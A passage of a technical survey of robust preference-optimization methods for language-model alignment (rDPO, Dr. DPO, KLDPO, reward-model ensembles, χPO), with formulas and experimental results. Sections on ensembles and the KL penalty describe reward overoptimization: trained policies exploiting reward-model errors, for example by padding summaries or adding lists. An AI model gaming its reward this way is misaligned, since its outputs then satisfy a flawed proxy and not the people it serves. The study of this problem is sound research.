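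The sample dialogues show why this may matter. When a user says that Facebook's new name is Meta, VRPO's answer agrees but falsely adds that Meta is the Greek word for "metamorphosis". GPT-4o-mini preferred it to DPO's short, correct answer for the additional background. In another dialogue, VRPO's answer claims that people can flap their arms about 12 times per second, and the judge praised its accuracy. VRPO also won about 95% of comparisons with the responses human raters had chosen in the HH dataset. Part of that margin may reflect the judge's preference for longer, more detailed answers.

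### DRPO on dialogue and summaries

Xu and colleagues tested two versions of DRPO. DRPO-BT takes its preference predictions from the reward model that PPO uses, and DRPO-GPM takes them from a general preference model. In each task, the models started from the same base model and used the same data.

On HH, DRPO-GPM did best. DRPO-BT did about as well as DPO and won 57% of comparisons with PPO. The comparison with PPO is the most informative about the correction because both policies learned from the same reward model, although their objectives also differ. The methods ranked similarly at lower temperatures.

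PPO was difficult to train on HH. When the reward model had trained for too long, the policy collapsed into repeating high-scoring tokens despite the KL penalty. Xu and colleagues therefore used the reward model from the first of three epochs, which was 72.1% accurate, and searched over KL weights and learning rates for PPO. They did no comparable search for DRPO, so better tuning doesn't explain its lead.

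On TL;DR, both versions of DRPO clearly beat DPO and PPO. The reference policy came from a different dataset and was probably wrong, which should hurt DPO more than DRPO. The result fits the theory, but the experiment had no correct reference policy for comparison. Xu and colleagues trained only policies with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer in these experiments, citing limited hardware.

### Comparisons with stronger rivals

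The abstract that Ye and colleagues posted in spring 2025 reported that GPT-4o-mini, standing in for human raters, favoured 77–81% of VRPO's responses on HH "over baselines". In practice, that range described the comparison with DPO, against which VRPO's win rates in the table run from 78% to 81%. The revised abstract reports 53–98% because Ye and colleagues added more baselines and the new range covers all of them. The result against DPO did not change.

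The closest result was against Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO that gives less weight to preference pairs whose labels look unreliable. VRPO won 53% to 64% of the time, depending on the temperature. Neither paper gives the number of test prompts, so it is unclear whether the 53% reflects a real advantage or chance. The revised experiments also included rDPO and cDPO, which allow for a fixed share of flipped labels. Ye and colleagues set that share to 10%, the value that had worked best on HH in earlier work, and otherwise mostly kept default settings.

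The researchers also tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions that goes beyond the HH dialogues, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The benchmark normally compares each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own, but all the small models did badly against those, so the researchers used the supervised model's answers instead. VRPO won 93.8% of these comparisons, Dr. DPO won 90.9%, and DRPO won 84.8%, or 86.4% after an adjustment for length.

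In these figures, DRPO's win rate is about six points below Dr. DPO's, despite DRPO's stronger guarantees, and VRPO's is only three points above Dr. DPO's. Dr. DPO reweights DPO's loss and needs neither a second preference model nor newly generated responses. However, the figures don't come from direct contests between the three methods, and good policies are hard to distinguish when the win rate against a weak opponent is above 90%.

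## Losses built for wrong labels and shifted data

Keeping DPO's dataset and changing only how much each comparison counts takes less computation than VRPO or DRPO. Developers do this because raters mislabel some pairs, and because the people and prompts in the data can differ from those the model later serves. In both cases the policy predicts some comparisons badly. Methods for wrong labels mostly reduce the influence of these comparisons, while methods for shifted data increase it.

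### Two corrections for flipped labels

The margin m is the policy's implied reward for the response labelled as the winner minus its implied reward for the other response. DPO's loss on a pair is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m). Suppose each label flips with the same probability ε, below one half.

Conservative DPO (cDPO) comes from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO. It averages the losses for the two possible labels:

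L_cDPO = (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term and rescale the result. They call the method robust DPO (rDPO):

L_rDPO = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

In an example with ε = 0.1, a pair's correct label gives a margin of 1. If the label has flipped, the loss uses a margin of −1 instead.

| Loss | Correct label (90%) | Flipped label (10%) | Average |
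|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.413 |
| cDPO | 0.413 | 1.213 | 0.493 |
| rDPO | 0.188 | 1.438 | 0.313 |

Only rDPO averages 0.313, the loss that DPO would have on the clean label, so only rDPO is unbiased. This holds for any margin. Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the two losses simplify to

L_cDPO = ℓ(m) + ε · m

L_rDPO = ℓ(m) − ε · m/(1 − 2ε)

Flipping preference labels with probability ε raises the average DPO loss by ε times the true margin. rDPO corrects for this by subtracting ε/(1 − 2ε) times the observed margin. Since flips shrink the average observed margin to 1 − 2ε times the true one, the subtracted term averages ε times the true margin and cancels the increase. cDPO adds a multiple of the observed margin instead, so its average is further from the clean loss than DPO's.

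In the earlier example, 73% of people prefer answer A, and a flip rate of 10% reduces the fitted reward gap from 1 to 0.77. With unlimited data, rDPO restores the gap to 1 and cDPO reduces it further, to 0.61. With β = 0.5, the policy picks A 88% of the time with rDPO, 82% with DPO and 77% with cDPO.

cDPO is better understood as a guard against overconfidence. If a pair has only one label, DPO can keep widening the margin forever, while cDPO's loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 for ε = 0.1. rDPO has the opposite tendency. On such a pair its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, without any lower limit. Chowdhury and colleagues' proofs exclude this by assuming bounded parameters. In practice, only the limits of the network, the other pairs in the data and the length of training keep the margins finite.

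Another way to allow for flipped labels is to include the probability of a flip, ε, in the likelihood, which gives the loss −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]. Chowdhury and colleagues show that cDPO's loss is an upper bound on this loss, and they criticise both as biased estimates of the clean loss. A biased loss can still have its minimum where the clean loss does, and with unlimited data, minimising this one also returns the gap in the example to 1. The loss never falls below −log(1 − ε).

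### What rDPO costs

rDPO needs to know the flip rate. If the developer sets ε to 0.2 in the example, when the true rate is 0.1, the fitted gap is 1.43 instead of 1. At 0.35, no finite gap minimises the loss, because so many flips could not have left 68% of the labels in favour of A. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known rate in their theory and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

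The correction also adds noise. For a true margin m, random flips give the rDPO loss a variance of

ε(1 − ε) · m²/(1 − 2ε)²

At a margin of 1, this variance is 0.14 for ε = 0.1, 6 for ε = 0.4 and about 25 for ε = 0.45. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance stays bounded if the loss is not divided by 1 − 2ε. But leaving out the division also shrinks the average loss, so it does not make the preferences easier to learn.

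"Provably Robust DPO: Aligning Language Models with Noisy Feedback" proves that, with good coverage, the error in the policy's parameters is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of parameters and ε is the fraction of labels that are flipped. The result is simplest for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features of the text. By this bound, matching DPO's accuracy on clean data takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 10%, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%.

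All of this assumes every label is equally likely to flip. If raters make more mistakes on long or technical answers, a single flip rate corrects some pairs too much and others too little. Newer methods estimate a separate flip probability for each pair from its features and train that estimator together with the policy.

### Tests of rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on IMDb film reviews. GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on the reviews, generated four continuations of each review's opening, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them and flipped each label with 40% probability. After 1,000 steps on the flipped labels, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the same flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88, cDPO 0.83, IPO 0.82 and SLiC 0.90.

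They also applied the corrections to a separate reward model and trained a policy on it with PPO. The average reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with cDPO's and 0.94 with rDPO's. Smoothing the labels therefore helped a reward model even though it hurt DPO.

The film review test suits rDPO well. The label flips were random and equally likely for every pair, and the clean label always favoured the better review, so a policy could keep widening its margins without harm. Real raters disagree about many pairs, and a policy's margin on those pairs can be too wide.

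To test real preferences, the researchers used Anthropic's HH dialogues without flipping any labels. Of the four values of ε they tried, 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. With Llama 2 7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved the supervised model's win rate against the chosen responses by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and cDPO by 39.2%. With GPT-2 Large and a Llama 2 judge, the improvements were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. Changing ε also changes how strongly every pair affects training, so the best ε doesn't measure how many HH labels are wrong.

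rDPO has become a ready-made option. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a guide to the open-source training library TRL, lists it among the built-in losses, with a flip rate that the user sets. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also described cDPO, but the newer list of losses has no entry for cDPO or for Dr. DPO.

### Dr. DPO

Dr. DPO doesn't need an estimate of the flip rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replace DPO's average loss with

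L_Dr = −β′ · log E[exp(−ℓ(m)/β′)]

where the average is over the dataset and β′ is a new parameter, separate from the KL weight β. The gradient of this loss is DPO's gradient with each pair multiplied by

w = exp(−ℓ(m)/β′) / E[exp(−ℓ(m)/β′)]

A pair with a high loss gets a low weight. With the default β′ = 1, the weight exp(−ℓ(m)) equals σ(m), the probability that the policy assigns to the observed label. A pair whose label has a 90% chance under the policy therefore gets nine times the weight of a pair whose label has a 10% chance. A very large β′ gives every pair the same weight, as in DPO, and a small β′ almost removes the pairs whose labels the policy contradicts.

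When training starts, the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight. The policy first learns patterns that most labels share. Pairs that contradict those patterns then lose influence, whether the rater made a mistake or had an unusual but genuine preference.

The difference matters when people really disagree. In the example where 73% prefer A, suppose no labels are flipped and training can set the gap freely. With β′ = 2, Dr. DPO fits a gap of 2 instead of 1. With β′ = 1 or less, it widens the gap without limit, and the policy ends up always answering A. That is the right result if the other 27% of labels are all mistakes, but not if they come from people with different tastes.

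Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on HH with Pythia 2.8B, flipping up to 40% of the training labels at random. They measured how often the implied reward ranked held-out pairs correctly, and how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to the dataset's chosen one. The table gives both in percent:

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% |
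|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO did best in every column. At a flip rate of 30%, its accuracy was 62.7%, against 61.5% for IPO. With Llama 2 13B, it won 63.7% of comparisons, against 60.5% for rDPO, 59.1% for DPO and 53.5% for cDPO. With 40% of labels flipped, the KL divergence from the reference was 7.96 for Dr. DPO and 8.32 for DPO. Dr. DPO's gains therefore did not come simply from moving further from the reference, and the unlimited widening did not appear in training runs of this length.

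Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% to 61.7% when the researchers flipped 40% of the labels, even though its accuracy fell by more than seven points. Wrong labels are unlikely to have made the answers better, so the increase may come from chance or a bias in the judge. Either could also explain part of Dr. DPO's lead over other methods. The evidence for rDPO on unaltered HH data is also mixed, since rDPO beat DPO in Chowdhury and colleagues' tests but had a lower win rate than DPO with Pythia.

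Wu and colleagues also studied a bad reference policy by adding poor text to the supervised fine-tuning data and leaving the comparisons unchanged. The best value of β was lower when the text was worse, because the policy had to move further from its starting point. On film reviews with only low-quality text, β = 0.01 did better than 0.1. But with 40% of the preference labels flipped, lowering β did not restore DPO to its performance with unflipped labels.

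### Preparing for different users

A dataset with perfectly accurate labels can still represent the wrong people. If most raters are young and most later users are old, the policy will mainly fit the preferences of the young. Distributionally robust optimization handles this by training for the worst case over an ambiguity set, which here is the collection of data distributions within some distance of the training data:

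min over π of max over P in the ambiguity set of E_P[ℓ(m)]

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) develop two versions in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. KLDPO measures the distance by KL divergence, so the worst case can only change how often each existing comparison appears. It weights comparisons in proportion to exp(ℓ(m)/τ), and a smaller τ concentrates the weight on those with the highest losses.

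WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Its worst case can include prompts and responses close to the data but not in it. Solving this exactly is impractical, so Xu, Vemuri and colleagues add a penalty to the DPO loss:

L_WDPO = E[ℓ] + ρ · √(E[‖∇_z ℓ‖²])

where z is the training example and ρ sets the strength. The penalty is large when a small change in the example would change the loss a lot. Text itself has no gradient, so an implementation has to measure the change in a continuous representation such as word embeddings.

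Here too, the robust methods have a weaker statistical guarantee than DPO. For policies with log-probabilities linear in fixed features, the proven error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons for both robust methods, and with the square root for DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for DPO. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove this gap. Their proofs also require good coverage under every distribution in the ambiguity set.

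### Why the weights go in opposite directions

Suppose a dataset has two pairs, with losses of 0.1 and 1.0. With β′ = 1, Dr. DPO counts the first pair 1.42 times and the second 0.58 times. KLDPO with τ = 1 swaps these two weights.

Both losses choose new weights for the data and charge for moving away from equal ones. Write D for the dataset and Q for its reweighted version:

Dr. DPO: min over Q of E_Q[ℓ] + β′ · KL(Q ‖ D)

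KLDPO: max over Q of E_Q[ℓ] − τ · KL(Q ‖ D)

Dr. DPO trains on the most favourable reweighting of the data, because its formula maximises the log-likelihood over possible datasets, which is the same as minimising the loss. Wu and colleagues describe this as optimising for the worst case. Dr. DPO's loss can also be lower than the loss under other distributions in the set, although they claim it is an upper bound. In the two-pair example, Dr. DPO's loss is 0.45, while the average loss on the original dataset, which is in the set, is 0.55.

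Each approach assumes a different reason for a high loss. If the label is wrong, the pair should count for less, because learning from it makes the policy worse. The pair should count for more if it comes from a kind of user or prompt that the data underrepresent. A formula that uses only the loss can't distinguish these cases, because the loss can be equally high in both.

The next table shows how strongly one pair pushes the policy towards its labelled winner, with ε = 0.1, β′ = 1 and τ = 1. For Dr. DPO and KLDPO, it leaves out the division by the average weight.

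| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 2.72 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.05 | 20.09 |

rDPO does not try to identify the flipped pairs. It pushes harder than DPO on every pair, including the flipped ones, and relies on correct labels being in the majority. Dr. DPO pushes hardest on pairs about which the policy is undecided. KLDPO pushes hardest where the policy is confidently wrong, so a few flipped labels can dominate its training. In the example with 73% in favour of A, KLDPO with τ = 1 fits a gap of only 0.5, which gives the minority more influence on the policy.

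### Tests under shifted preferences

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues compared WDPO and KLDPO with DPO under three kinds of shift. In the first test, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded fear in the text and gave a little weight to anger. They then measured the reward while increasing the weight on anger. DPO did best close to the training mixture and got much worse as the mixture changed, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly stable.

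The second test used Llama 3.2 1B and prompts from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately, supplied the preferences. The researchers trained on equal mixtures of two qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and tested on five measures, three of them absent from training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five. These first two tests change the definition of a good answer but don't include any wrong labels.

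In the third test, the preferences came from ArmoRM's overall score. For each prompt, the researchers paired the best and worst of ten responses, then evaluated the trained models on standard benchmarks. The table gives scores in percent, with τ = 0.005 and ρ = 0.005. Because computing power was limited, the researchers compared only KLDPO with DPO for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | 3B, DPO | 3B, WDPO | 3B, KLDPO | 8B, DPO | 8B, KLDPO |
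|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 55 | 62 | 74 | 62 | 72 |
| Mixed hard tasks (BBH) | 45 | 45 | 46 | 50 | 51 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 8 | 6 | 19 | 3 | 24 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 24 | 25 | 26 | 29 | 29 |
| Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | 36 | 36 | 35 | 44 | 34 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 30 | 30 | 32 | 33 | 37 |

KLDPO's gains were mostly in instruction following and mathematics, and the larger model lost ten points in multistep reasoning. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the differences were small except in instruction following, where the best KLDPO run scored 56% and DPO scored 48%.

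A score of 3% in mathematics is very low for the 8-billion-parameter model, and lower than the smaller model's 8%. DPO may have damaged abilities the model already had. KLDPO fits smaller reward gaps, which would keep the policy closer to its starting point and preserve more of those abilities. The main comparison has no scores for the untuned models, so it can't distinguish this explanation from real robustness to new preferences. A DPO run with a larger β would have been a useful baseline.

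At τ = 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's counts more than seven times as much. Training then depends almost entirely on the few hardest pairs, and the experiments did not test what happens when some of those pairs have flipped labels.

Mandal and colleagues (2025) apply the same worst-case idea to changes in prompts or tasks, for both reward-based RLHF and DPO. According to Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, the ambiguity set in that work uses the total variation distance. With a radius of 0.1, the worst case moves up to 10% of the probability from the prompts with the lowest losses to those with the highest. Mandal and colleagues' guarantees concern how well training minimises the robust loss, while those for WDPO and KLDPO also concern the policy's parameters.

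If developers know which group each comparison comes from, they can reweight groups instead of single pairs. Group robust preference optimization, a method from 2024, computes a DPO loss for each group and trains on the weighting of the groups that gives the highest loss. A few flipped labels affect a group's average loss less than they affect the weight of a single pair, but many datasets do not record who the raters were.

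### Outliers and filters

R3M, from Bukharin and colleagues (2024), treats corrupted comparisons as rare outliers. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, summarise it as fitting a reward model with an ℓ₁-regularised likelihood. In a simple model of this kind, each comparison i has its own correction δ_i:

L = Σ [−log σ(m_i + δ_i) + λ · |δ_i|]

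The penalty keeps δ_i at zero for most pairs. When the reward model's scores strongly contradict a label, accounting for the contradiction with a positive δ_i adds less to the loss than changing the rewards would. This caps each pair's push at λ. With λ = 0.6, a pair with a margin of −3 has a push of 0.6, compared with 0.95 under DPO and 0.05 under Dr. DPO.

R3M's guarantees hold only if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. They don't cover a constant flip rate, where the number of flipped labels grows in proportion to the data. R3M therefore suits data with occasional gross errors, while rDPO suits data with labels flipped at random at a constant rate.

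Other methods filter suspected errors or give them less weight, as *ROPO* (2024) does. The paper cites studies that found 20% to 40% noise in preference data, and one in which a ten-point rise in the noise rate cut DPO's win rate by 30%. The damage varies widely between experiments. In Wu and colleagues' test, flipping 40% of the labels reduced DPO's win rate by only about five points. The noise estimates also include ambiguous preferences, so a filter that removed every pair counted as noise would discard honest disagreements as well as mistakes.

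### Several imperfect sources

Preference labels often come from a mixture of raters, experts and AI judges, each with its own bias. Shi and colleagues study how much adding sources can reduce regret, the policy's total shortfall from the best policy over K rounds. In each round, M sources compare the policy's response with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from those of an ideal judge by a total of at most ω over all the rounds.

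Their algorithm gives comparisons different weights according to how much imperfection they may contain. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

√(K/M) + ω

They prove that no algorithm can do better than the larger of these two terms in the worst case. Averaging over more sources reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that the sources share.

Suppose that K = 10,000 and every source is off by one percentage point in each round, so ω = 100. With four sources, √(K/M) is 50, and with sixteen it is 25, so the total falls only from 150 to 125. Shi and colleagues also construct a case in which pooling all the labels as if they were unbiased gives a regret of order ω√K, or K if that is smaller. With these numbers it is 10,000, equal to the number of rounds, so the policy may never improve.

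These are worst-case results for a policy that keeps collecting new comparisons, whereas DPO and its variants usually learn from a fixed dataset. The analysis also measures every source against one ideal judge. A rater who values brevity and one who values detail both count as imperfect if the ideal judge's preferences lie between theirs, even if each labelled every pair as intended.

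## Lowering rewards where the model is uncertain or data are thin

Reweighting comparisons adds no information about responses unlike any in the data, yet training can lead a policy towards those responses. Pessimistic methods lower their reward. Some train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Others penalise responses that the policy that generated the data would rarely have produced.

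### Three ways to combine reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that developers train for the same task and then combine. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates will usually get lower scores from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three rules for turning the scores r₁, …, r_k of one response into a single reward:

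mean: r̄ = (1/k) Σ r_i

minimum: min r_i

variance rule: r̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (r_i − r̄)²

Suppose four models score a response 0 and a fifth scores it 10. The mean is 2, so the policy still gains from exploiting the faulty model. The minimum is 0, and it protects against overrating as long as one model scores the response correctly. The variance rule gives 0.4 with λ = 0.1, but with λ = 0.5 it gives −6, which is lower than any of the five scores.

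The minimum and the variance rule need scores on a common scale. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, so two models can predict the same preferences even if one scores every response ten points higher. The minimum would then never use that model's scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which keeps every model's scores centred near zero.

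### The first experiments with ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reused Gao and colleagues' design with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the main proxy reward models had 44 million. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the output layer. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

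With best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Overoptimization did not occur with the minimum or the variance rule, but it did with the mean when some labels were wrong.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which lost much of the improvement. Larger reward models and more data improved on the ensemble's gains, but adding a fifth model to an ensemble of four helped little.

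Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preferences and came to a less favourable conclusion. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, so that they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model.

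The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models pretrained separately disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 new responses was best, and their disagreement grew as a policy was trained against one of them.

Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. When the largest reward models selected Reddit summaries by their average score, the selected summary beat the supervised model's 90% of the time with separate pretraining and 87.3% with shared pretraining, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. These wins were judged by a larger reward model that was trained on the same comparisons and may share the ensemble's errors. With PaLM 2 as the judge, ensembles still did better than single reward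 models, but the win rates showed more overoptimization during reinforcement learning. The rule for combining scores made little difference, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall.

Reward model ensembles work better when each member is pretrained separately, but this takes more compute than fine-tuning every member from the same pretrained model.

### Errors that every member shares

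Eisenstein and colleagues also found five changes in the policies' answers that ensembles failed to prevent, even when the ensemble members were pretrained separately. About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data contained a list, compared with roughly half of the policy's responses after training. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the original post. News summaries from policies trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so no way of combining their scores could have revealed a problem.

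Suppose each ensemble member's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation 0.5. Averaging five members reduces the variance to 0.6, and averaging any number of them can't bring it below 0.5. The variance rule doesn't help with this remaining part, because an error that all members share creates no disagreement between them.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on the average of more and more reward models approaches the policy that the true reward would produce, provided the models' errors are unbiased. If the models share errors, a gap remains. The paper also shows that the damage grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. Overrating a response by one point multiplies its weight in the optimal policy by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25.

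Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad. But far from the training data, all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This may also explain why results looked better in the experiments with a gold reward model. Those preferences came from a neural network, and may be easier for smaller networks to imitate than human preferences.

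### One formula for all three rules

The three rules began as heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from a single formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random variable with distribution p, for example an equal chance of each ensemble member's score. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but has to pay a KL cost for doing so. The effective reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

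r̃ = min over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The solution follows the same steps as the derivation of the optimal policy. Define

Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / M, where M = E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Substituting this into the adversary's objective gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log M

The last term does not depend on Q, and the KL divergence is zero at Q = Q*, so

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

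For large β, this expands to r̄ − σ²/(2β) plus smaller terms, where r̄ is the mean of the rewards and σ² is their variance. The formula approaches the mean as β grows, and the minimum as β approaches zero, because the lowest score then dominates the average. If the rewards are normally distributed, the smaller terms are all zero and the formula is exactly the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

If eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2, the mean score is 1.2 and the minimum is −2.

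| β | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |

These figures use the sample variance, which divides by k − 1 rather than k. Dividing by k changes the last two entries for the variance rule to −0.08 and −3.92. In either case, the rule at β = 0.25 gives a reward below every member's score, and so below any weighted average of the ten scores. The exact formula stays 0.40 above the minimum, because that is the adversary's penalty for putting all the probability on two of the ten models.

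Training the policy on a single reward model would multiply the response's weight, relative to a response that all ten models score 0, by exp(r_i/β). At β = 1, this factor is 7.4 for the eight favourable models and 0.14 for the two unfavourable ones. Averaging the scores raises the weight by the geometric mean of the ten factors, 3.3, while the pessimistic formula lowers it by multiplying it by their harmonic mean, 0.63.

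Uncertainty alone doesn't require lowering the reward. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian treatment, in which exp(r/β) is proportional to the chance that a response is the right one, leads to a reward of β log E[exp(r/β)]. This gives 1.78 at β = 1, so disagreement raises the reward above the mean. The minus signs are a choice made to guard against exploitation of the reward model's errors.

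The paper is theoretical and reports no training experiments. Its default of λ = 1/(2β) is also far larger than the value used in earlier practice. The 2023 PPO experiments used λ = 0.1 with a KL weight of 0.01, for which the default would be 50. At such a small β, the exact formula is almost the same as taking the minimum, the rule that did worse in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Hahami and colleagues allow a separate coefficient for the adversary, but this brings back the need to tune a coefficient.

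These rules also need a good estimate of the uncertainty. With an ensemble of five members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true value. Alternatives to an ensemble include a Bayesian output layer, which gives each reward a normal distribution, and reward models that learn the whole reward distribution so that training can use its lower quantiles. Hahami and colleagues also cite Xu and others (2025), who fine-tune the reward model itself to be pessimistic.

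### Why a KL penalty is too weak

Pessimism can also rely on the data instead of on disagreement between models. In standard RLHF the KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that it measures the wrong quantity. Let e be the reward model's error on a response, ignoring any constant that applies to the whole prompt, and define the coverage coefficient

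C(π) = E_π[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

Importance weights, as in DRPO, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality give

E_π[|e|] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · |e|] ≤ √C(π) · √(E_ref[e²])

With enough comparisons, the reward model's error on the reference policy's responses is small. The quantity C(π) limits how much larger the error can be on the trained policy's responses. C(π) equals 1 when the two policies are identical, and up to a constant it is the chi-squared divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy.

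Suppose a policy gives one particular response 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. If the reference policy gives that response once in 1,000 responses, the KL divergence is 0.37 and C(π) is 11. If it gives that response once in a million, the KL divergence rises to 1.06 and C(π) to about 10,000. With a typical error of 0.1 on the reference policy's responses, the bound on the average error rises from 0.33 to 10. A dataset of ordinary size would contain no example of the rarer response, yet the KL penalty is less than three times as large.

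### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues therefore charge the policy for C(π) as well. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), aims to maximise

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − (β/2) · (C(π) − 1) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term remains for a technical reason. A chi-squared penalty alone can reduce the probability of some responses to exactly zero, and the formula that expresses the reward through the policy then fails. With both terms, the reward is βφ(π/π_ref) plus a constant for the prompt, where φ(z) = z + log z. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

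L_χPO = −E[log σ(βφ(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − βφ(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))]

χPO replaces the log z in DPO with z + log z, which takes one line of code. The full method also clips the difference inside the sigmoid to a fixed range.

The extra term matters most for responses that the policy makes much more likely. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000. The mixed penalty limits this factor to about 11.

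Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four responses. In a version with ten comparisons, the reference policy gives response A half the time, B and C 5% each, and D 40%. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for both C and D. The ten comparisons have a 12% chance of including neither B nor C. In that case, the data can't distinguish the true reward function from one with B and C swapped. If those are the only two candidates, training may settle on the wrong one.

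With β = 0.1, DPO gives response C 94% of the time, and the expected true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03. DPO also reduces the probability of A, which does well in the data, from 50% to 6%. χPO fits the same wrong rewards but gives A 72% of the time and C 26%, for an expected true reward of 0.36. In this small example, raising β to 0.55 would bring DPO's expected true reward up to 0.34. But Huang and colleagues prove with a more elaborate construction that sometimes no value of β works well for DPO.

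Their main theorem bounds how far the trained policy's expected reward can fall below that of any other policy π*. With n preference comparisons, the shortfall is at most of order √(C(π*)/n), multiplied by factors that depend on the range of the rewards and the size of the policy class. The data therefore need to cover only the policy one hopes to match. The guarantee for DPO depends on the largest C(π) of any policy that training could choose, so the data must cover even irrelevant policies well.

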